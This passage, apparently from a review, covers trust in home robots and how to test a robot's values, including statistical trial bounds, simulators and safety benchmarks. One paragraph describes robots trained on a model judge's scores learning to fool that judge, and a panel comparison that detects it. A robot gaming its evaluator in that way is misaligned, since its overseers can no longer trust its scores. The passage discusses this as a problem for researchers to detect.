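Shared values are also only one reason to trust a machine. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes three: the machine's performance, the process by which it works, and its purpose, meaning what its designers intended it to do. Shared values mainly concern purpose, so they are no evidence that the gripper will hold the cup. The review also cites research on personal relationships which found that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on their reliability. That could be a disadvantage with a robot, because a family convinced that it puts the toddler first might excuse near misses that should have made them stop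 using it for hot drinks.

### Following a robot that seems faulty

People may also rely on a robot they don't consider trustworthy. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests. According to a press release about the study, Cision's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, the robot asked 40 participants to pour orange juice into a plant pot, throw away unopened letters and log into a password-protected laptop, and almost 90 per cent followed its instructions.

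The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but did not seem to substantially affect whether they complied with its requests. Compliance did depend on the type of request, including whether its effects could be undone. People may have complied for reasons other than trust in the robot, since a participant in a university's robot house can reasonably assume that the researchers would not let anything terrible happen. A visitor who obeys a family's robot might assume the same of the family.

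This gap between what people say and do makes questionnaires a poor test of reliance. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite the opposite case, in which feedback about a system's performance increased people's reported trust without a matching change in how they used it. They recommend that designers try to influence behaviour, such as which tasks people delegate and when they switch the machine off, because researchers can observe it directly.

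A robot's appearance can also change how much people trust it, even when its abilities stay the same. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research in which cuter robot faces seemed more trustworthy. They warn that makers of home robots use expressive faces, soft fabrics and selected demonstration videos to build trust before buyers have seen the robot work. China's limits on fostering emotional attachment do not solve this problem, because a robot's face can make people overestimate its abilities even if the robot is not designed to foster attachment.

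### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's abilities. People may misuse a machine they trust too much, or reject a useful one they trust too little.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at grasping 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Suppose this person expects two robots, one at each level, to succeed 75 per cent of the time. That is 15 points too high for the first and 15 points too low for the second, so the average error would be zero and calibration would look perfect, even though the person has no basis for choosing the better robot.

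*Specificity* has two forms. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each of the robot's functions according to how well it performs that function. An adult with low functional specificity sees the robot fold towels perfectly and concludes that it can also carry tea. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the robot's ability does, for instance when steam fogs a camera or the toddler comes downstairs.

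How much trust is enough depends on the stakes as well as on ability. If a successful delivery is worth B, a failure costs C and the robot succeeds with probability p, then delegating the task is worthwhile only if

p · B > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (B + C).

For towels, where B and C might both be 1, a success rate above 50 per cent is enough. For tea, if a scald is 1,000 times as bad as a successful delivery is good, the robot needs to succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An adult who correctly believes that the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time at both tasks is well calibrated, but should carry the tea themselves and let the robot fold the towels.

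People are unlikely to notice the difference from their own experience. A robot that fails on average once in 50 deliveries has a 67 per cent chance of completing 20 without a failure. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want robots to make their limits visible, for example by showing people situations in which a learned policy is likely to fail. The tea robot's demonstration could include a cup of cold water and a child-sized doll half hidden by the sofa.

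### Reliance over weeks and months

Few studies seem to have followed people's reliance on home robots over time. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, researchers have measured trust in robots almost entirely by asking people once, after a brief encounter. They say researchers have largely not tested whether the design choices that make home robots appealing will hold up over the first year of use. A recent caregiving study they cite found that a single short interaction with a soft gripper significantly increased trust. This shows how quickly trust can form, but not whether it lasts or is deserved.

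None of the experiments above used a VLA, and Bhat and Shi's participants each completed only three missions. Pagliarani and colleagues are most concerned with people who become overconfident after many routine handovers, which a single session cannot capture. A suitable study would follow families for several months, record when they watch, interrupt or override the robot, and compare this with how often it makes mistakes.

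### What teamwork would still need

Real robots meet bystanders who never chose to rely on them, a situation the search game does not include. Robohub's *In automation we trust* describes 72 trials in which Serena Booth had a knee-high robot ask people to let it into a student residence. People who felt threatened by the robot were just as likely to help it get in as those who did not. A bystander's cooperation is therefore weak evidence of trust, and a toddler's is no evidence at all, because a toddler who lets the robot pass has not judged it.

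Players in the search game made every decision themselves, so they never had to take over from a machine they had stopped watching. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not intervene even as it crashed their aircraft. A cruise ship's crew failed to notice a navigation fault for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Research on automated driving is closer to this problem, but *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) still found little work on the psychological processes by which people calibrate their trust. Designers of home robots would also need to know how much warning an adult who has stopped watching the robot needs before taking over.

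After a robot is updated, the family's trust may take a long time to adjust. In Bhat and Shi's trust model, a long record makes trust slow to change. With the numbers used earlier, 36 successes raise trust to 0.95. If an update then made every recommendation bad, it would take 18 failures to bring trust back down to 0.5. Real people may react more strongly, and Pagliarani and colleagues think that a single unexplained lunge could outweigh many normal movements. The robot should at least announce its updates, so that the family does not have to learn from a lunge that it has changed.

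**Repair after failure.** Robohub reported an experiment that tested how BERT2, a humanoid robot assistant, might recover people's trust after dropping a polystyrene egg. Most users preferred an expressive, communicative robot over a more efficient one that made fewer errors, even though the expressive robot took 50 per cent longer. They also reacted well to its apology. But an apology does not improve a robot's grip, so it could restore trust that the robot no longer merits. A robot that drops a cup of tea should explain what went wrong, if it can identify the cause, and carry only cold drinks until someone has fixed the fault and tested the repair.

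## What a test of a robot's values can show

Testers can check whether a repair has stopped a robot from dropping cups by having it carry a few hundred cups of water. Checking whether the robot puts a toddler's safety ahead of an adult's hurry is harder, because nobody can observe a priority directly. Testers see the robot's answers and movements in particular situations and have to infer how it will act in others.

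### What each kind of test observes

| Test | What testers observe | What they miss | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about text or pictures | The model's judgement of a danger | Whether that judgement affects movement | The model recognises such dangers when asked |
| Simulated tasks | Every contact and distance in a run | Real friction, sensor noise and damage | The policy behaves this way in these simulated scenes |
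| Learned world simulators | A predicted video of what the robot's movements cause | Whatever the video model gets wrong, and anything after the clip ends | One policy is probably better than another |
| Trials on real robots | Actual movement and contact | Rare failures, and hazards too dangerous to stage | A limit on the failure rate in scenes like these |
| Records from use | Real households over long periods | Near misses that nobody noticed | The rate of recorded failures for this version, as families used it |

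A high score on questions shows little about how a robot will move, partly because some dangers arise only during movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" when a person's hand is near the block. Testers can't tell from the instruction and the first image whether the robot will touch the hand, so they have to run the policy. In this case, the gripper did make contact.

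Choromanski and colleagues tested robot policies for unsafe behavior in a learned simulator. They trained Google's Veo 2 video model to predict what a robot's four cameras will show after a given series of movements. The policy reacts to the predicted images, the model predicts the results, and the cycle repeats. Researchers can use an image editor to add a hazard to the opening scene, without putting a real hand or a pair of scissors in the robot's way. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight policies and five tabletop tasks. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and when the researchers restaged the unsafe scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes.

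The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so testers cannot treat the simulator's failure rate as the real one. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the simulation. Each run also lasted only eight seconds, so it could show a robot setting hot tea on a low table but not a toddler reaching the tea two minutes later.

Trials on real robots avoid doubts about whether a simulator's physics is accurate, but they produce little data. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most studies try a policy only about 20 to 40 times. Sinha and colleagues add that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, so testers use mannequins and lukewarm water in place of people and hot water. Such tests can't show how a robot would respond to a person's sudden movements, such as lunging for a cup.

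Records of robots used in homes cover real toddlers, but families' actions affect what gets recorded. If an adult always steps in before the robot reaches the play mat, the log shows no accidents, but it also doesn't show what the robot would have done alone.

### A driving test for values

A tester who could examine the robot's objective would not need to wait for accidents. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a "driver's test" made up of a few questions that would certify any robot's reward function as agreeing with a person's. They call a robot's policy π′ ε-value aligned if, in every state s,

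V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε.

V*(s) is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from state s onwards, and V^π′(s) is the expected reward of the robot's policy from the same state. Both are calculated with the person's reward function. Alignment is exact when ε is 0.

The test does not have to recover the robot's whole reward function. Suppose a family considers one close pass with hot tea as bad as 60 seconds of delay. Their house has three places where the robot must choose between a close pass and a detour, and the detours take 10, 20 and 120 seconds. The family wants the first two detours but not the third. If the robot's reward function subtracts a for each second and b for each close pass, it agrees with the family when

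b > 10a, b > 20a and b < 120a.

The last two conditions imply the first, so it is enough to ask whether the robot would take the 20-second detour and whether it would take the 120-second one. A robot with a = 1 and b = 25 passes the test, and it will choose as the family would in all three places. But the test certifies the robot for only this environment. If the family moves to a house with a 40-second detour, for example, this robot will make the close pass.

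Brown and colleagues prove that such a test can be exact under three conditions. The robot must always choose the best action according to some reward function. That function must be a weighted sum of features the robot shares with the tester. The tester must be able to query the robot's weights, its rewards, its estimates of long-term value or its preferences between paths. Observing actions alone is not enough, because a robot that acts correctly once may act differently the next time it is in the same state.

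In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, two preference questions were enough to verify any robot that met the conditions. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues first had to learn the reward function from a simulated person's choices. The best tests then classified robots with 100 per cent accuracy, one of them with only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72 per cent accurate. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments would be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of others, but the tester would need to see the robot's entire optimal policy in both.

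A VLA falls outside the exact case because it has no explicit reward function to query, and nothing guarantees that its movements maximise one. Many VLAs also sample their movements from a distribution, so the same scene can lead to different paths. A tester could ask a VLA in words which path it prefers, but its answer may not match how it moves. Brown and colleagues point out that approximate tests need only a tester whose reward function is roughly a weighted sum of features, so a VLA could take one. Passing would be evidence about the situations in the test, but it would not prove anything about other situations.

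Like CIRL, the method considers only one person's values, so a robot that passes the adult's test may fail the grandparent's.

### How many clean trials are enough

Without access to a reward function, testers have to count violations. If a robot breaks a rule with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

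p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Here is what that allows for a home robot that does 50 tasks a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Nearly five a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every two days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 200 days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the trials cannot show that it is. At three minutes per trial, 30,000 trials would take one robot about 190 eight-hour days. If the robot committed a single violation, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require about 47,000 trials.

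The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers run 300 deliveries as ten repeats in each of 30 rooms, and the room's layout alone determines whether the robot fails. They have only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The trials must resemble actual use too. If the toddler is present for only 75 of the 300 deliveries, the bound on violations near the toddler is about 4 per cent.

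Testers need fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a toddler approaches the cup in one delivery out of 100, and the robot never spills tea on anyone otherwise. To show that the robot scalds someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries, testers need to show a rate below 1 in 100 when a toddler approaches, which takes 300 trials without a scald. This works only if testers know how often toddlers approach and have found every dangerous situation.

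A large fleet could also provide enough trials. A thousand homes produce 50,000 tasks a day, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by the first evening if someone checks every run and finds no failures. But this would expose the families to the risk the test was meant to measure.

### Getting more from each real trial

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Testers run n scenes both on the real robot and in simulation, and N further scenes in simulation only. If Y is a real score and f a simulated one, the estimate of real performance is

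(1/n) · Σ(Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) · Σfᵢ.

The first sum covers the n paired scenes and measures the simulator's bias, and the second covers all the simulated scenes. If the real robot averages 0.70 on the paired scenes, and the simulator averages 0.60 on those scenes and 0.62 overall, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.60) + 0.62 = 0.72. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid no matter how poor the simulator is.

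One test of SureSim used a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 objects tested both on the real arm and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the width of the confidence interval for one policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25 per cent fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone would have needed to get an interval that narrow. For a second policy, π0, the reduction was over 20 per cent. But when the test used only three starting positions where π0 did well, simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and the simulations did not reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

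That last result suggests the method may help less with rare accidents, because a robot that almost never spills gives the simulator very little real variation to predict. Even if the 25 per cent reduction did carry over, the number of trials needed would fall only from 30,000 to 22,500.

Testers can also save trials by stopping early, but they need a statistical test designed for repeated checks. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between two identical robots about 14 per cent of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a valid alternative called STEP. Testers choose an acceptable rate of false conclusions and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, a precomputed rule determines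 from the two robots' success counts whether testers should declare a winner or continue. The rule spreads the permitted risk of error over all the checks. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, testers declare no winner.

STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best existing methods, but it records only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to partial credit and continuous measurements. It needed up to 70 per cent less testing than fixed-size tests, and up to 50 per cent less than sequential tests of success or failure. For the tea robot, testers could record how close the cup came to the toddler instead of waiting for a spill. The comparison would finish sooner and show which robot keeps the cup farther from the toddler, but it would not measure how often either robot scalds a child.

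### When people disagree about the right answer

Even a thousand trials cannot show what a robot should have done. Suppose 60 out of 100 people think it should stay with a grandparent and 40 think it should leave. If a benchmark treats the majority view as correct, a robot that always stays scores 100 per cent, even though 40 people disagree with its choice. If the benchmark instead scores the robot by the share of people who agree with it, no robot can score above 60 per cent.

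A test works best if it treats cases where people agree differently from cases where they disagree. Where nearly everyone agrees, as they do that a robot should not scald a toddler, testers can mark answers right or wrong. Where people disagree, testers can report how opinions divide and check whether the robot follows what its household has agreed. Han and colleagues ran a similar test by telling models which value to put first. This measures whether people can direct the robot's priorities, but not whether the household's agreement was fair or whether anyone represented the toddler's interests.

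### Who marks the test

Many of the benchmarks described earlier use a language model to write the scenes, mark the answers, or both. If the model that marks the answers has the same blind spots as the robot's model, it will approve the robot's mistakes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, reports that leading models make errors people easily avoid, such as marking a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. One model judge was also eight percentage points less accurate on generated video than on recordings of the same tasks, which matters if testers want a model to mark tests run in a learned simulator.

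Researchers usually defend a model judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but this rate can be high even if the judge misses every unsafe action. If 3 per cent of deliveries are unsafe, a judge that calls every delivery safe agrees with people 97 per cent of the time. Wan and colleagues therefore want researchers to report false approvals and false alarms separately, along with how often the human markers agree with each other.

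The problem gets worse when developers train the robot on a judge's scores, since training then rewards any behaviour that fools the judge. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the robot again with a panel of judges that played no part in training, and calculating

improvement according to the panel / improvement according to the training judge.

If the training judge's score rises from 60 to 90 and the panel's from 60 to 70, only a third of the improvement appears in the panel's scores. This comparison detects a robot that has learned to exploit the training judge's weaknesses, but it misses any weakness that every model on the panel shares, so people still need to mark a random sample.

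### Success, harm and refusal

Fan and colleagues found that robots often break safety limits while completing a task. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "unsafe success". In one of its simulated tasks, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. If the robot just moves the can, the bottle falls, but the robot still passes the usual check because the can is on the plate.

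Luo and colleagues built 97 such tasks, each with at least one safe solution, and tested four policies on them. In each task, the hazard was present at the start, arose during the movement, or remained afterwards. The policies completed the task in 33.7 per cent of runs but did so safely in only 9.8 per cent, so about 71 per cent of the successes were unsafe. Adding a general request to be safe raised the rate of safe completion to 10.1 per cent. Describing the specific hazard lowered it to 5.9 per cent, mainly because the policies completed fewer tasks.

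Counting violations alone is misleading too. The policy GR00T left the scene in a dangerous state less often than the others, in 39 per cent of the relevant runs. But it completed only 10.6 per cent of all tasks, and Luo and colleagues suspect that it rarely got far enough to leave a hazard. About four-fifths of its successes were unsafe, compared with 71 per cent for Cosmos3, the policy that completed the most tasks. By contrast, *SafeManip* (2026) audited seven policies and found that the most capable were often the least safe for each opportunity to cause harm. Which policy looks safer therefore depends partly on whether researchers divide violations by runs, successes or opportunities.

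Luo and colleagues make safe success their main measure, so a robot gains nothing by refusing or freezing. This works because every task in their benchmark has a safe solution. A test that also includes harmful requests needs both a separate score for correct refusals and paired safe tasks like those in *HazardArena*. Testers also find only the violations they thought to look for. Each of the 97 tasks checks one safety condition, so a robot could move a bottle correctly and break something else without losing a point.

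None of these measures distinguishes a spill that scalds someone from a spill on the floor. Sinha and colleagues call for metrics that separate failures by severity. For the tea robot, testers could report lukewarm deliveries, spills on the floor and spills on people separately, with an upper bound on how often each happens. The bound for spills on people would be the most important and the hardest to make small, because those spills should be the rarest.

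### Robots that change after the test

A robot may change after the test, either because a developer updates it or because it keeps learning in the home. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence about one configuration does not automatically hold after a material change. Wan and colleagues infer that SureSim's statistical correction for the simulator's bias would also need recalculating once retraining changes the situations the robot gets into.

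After each update, developers can rerun a fixed set of dangerous scenes, add new ones that the robot was not trained on, and release the update to a few supervised homes first. This will catch large changes but not small increases in rare failures. With monthly updates, one home produces about 1,500 tasks per version, so even if the robot never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 0.2 per cent. Developers could pool data across homes, but only if the robots have not learned different habits in different families.

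### One score or a profile

The best argument for a single score is that buyers and regulators have to make a single decision. A single score also keeps a manufacturer from advertising only its good results, and it gives researchers a clear target.

Combining results into one score requires weights, and the weights are value judgements. Suppose one robot scores 95 for obeying household privacy settings and 65 for keeping hot drinks away from children, while another scores 65 and 95. Both average 80, but a parent of a toddler would probably prefer the second. An average also hides what needs fixing. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Cosmos3 had the most safe successes, GR00T the fewest final hazards, and a policy called DreamZero the fewest violations during movement.

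One overall score is therefore hard to defend as a measure of how well a robot's values match people's. A profile with a published minimum for each serious harm is better, because it still leads to a yes-or-no decision but doesn't let politeness make up for scalding someone. The levels T0 to T5 follow similar logic. However, a good robot can fail by chance when it has to meet every minimum. If it has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten, so testers need enough trials to keep false failures rare.

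### A common test for the five approaches

Researchers have mostly tested the five approaches on different robots and tasks, so their results are not comparable. A common test could use seven versions of one robot, all with the same body, cameras, base model and demonstrations. One version would have no additions. Five would each add one approach:

- a reward function learned from the household's corrections and choices
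- a written constitution for the planner
- training under safety constraints
- legible movements and short explanations, with the robot and the household learning about each other
- physical and procedural limits, such as a lidded cup, a speed cap and a check before each task

The seventh would combine all five. Each team would get the same computing budget and the same number of hours with the participating households. Parents, older people and a burns nurse would help set the minimums before anyone saw the results.

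| Scene | What it tests | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Tea delivery past a moving, child-sized doll | A hazard that appeared in training | Safe success and closest distance |
| Tea delivery past a visitor on crutches | A hazard that did not appear in training | Safe success and closest distance |
| An order to leave tea on a low table, with the doll nearby | A harmless aim in a dangerous situation | Whether the robot finds a safer place |
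| An order to put away a walking frame, with its owner at home or in hospital | Harmful and harmless versions of one request | Refusal in one case, completion in the other |
| A dispute over reporting on the grandparent | A value conflict with no agreed answer | Whether the robot follows the household's agreed setting |
| A sudden push on the arm as it carries the cup | The harm that remains after a failure | Water that lands on the doll |

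Participants would also predict the robot's next movement during the deliveries, because mutual adaptation is supposed to help people anticipate the robot. Two people who did not know which version they were watching would mark a sample of the recordings.

Suppose the basic robot commits a violation in 10 per cent of hazardous scenes. Testers would need about 670 scenes per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 5 per cent, allowing for six comparisons with the basic version. The seven versions would take about 4,700 trials, or 30 eight-hour days at three minutes each. Stopping early could shorten the testing, as could simulation where it predicts the real results well. Testers would need more scenes if several came from one household, because those are not fully independent. The test would compare the approaches, but would be far too small to show that any of them keeps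 scalds below 1 in 10,000.

After the main trials, developers would update the base model in all seven versions, and the testers would repeat some scenes. A constitution might still work because its text stays the same, or the new model might interpret it differently. If constrained training helped with the doll but not with the visitor on crutches, the robot would have learned about particular hazards without learning to be careful around people. If the lidded cup led to just as many violations but much less water on the doll, counting violations would not show the lid's benefit. If the combined version did no better than the best single approach, that would suggest the approaches prevent the same failures or that some interfere with others.
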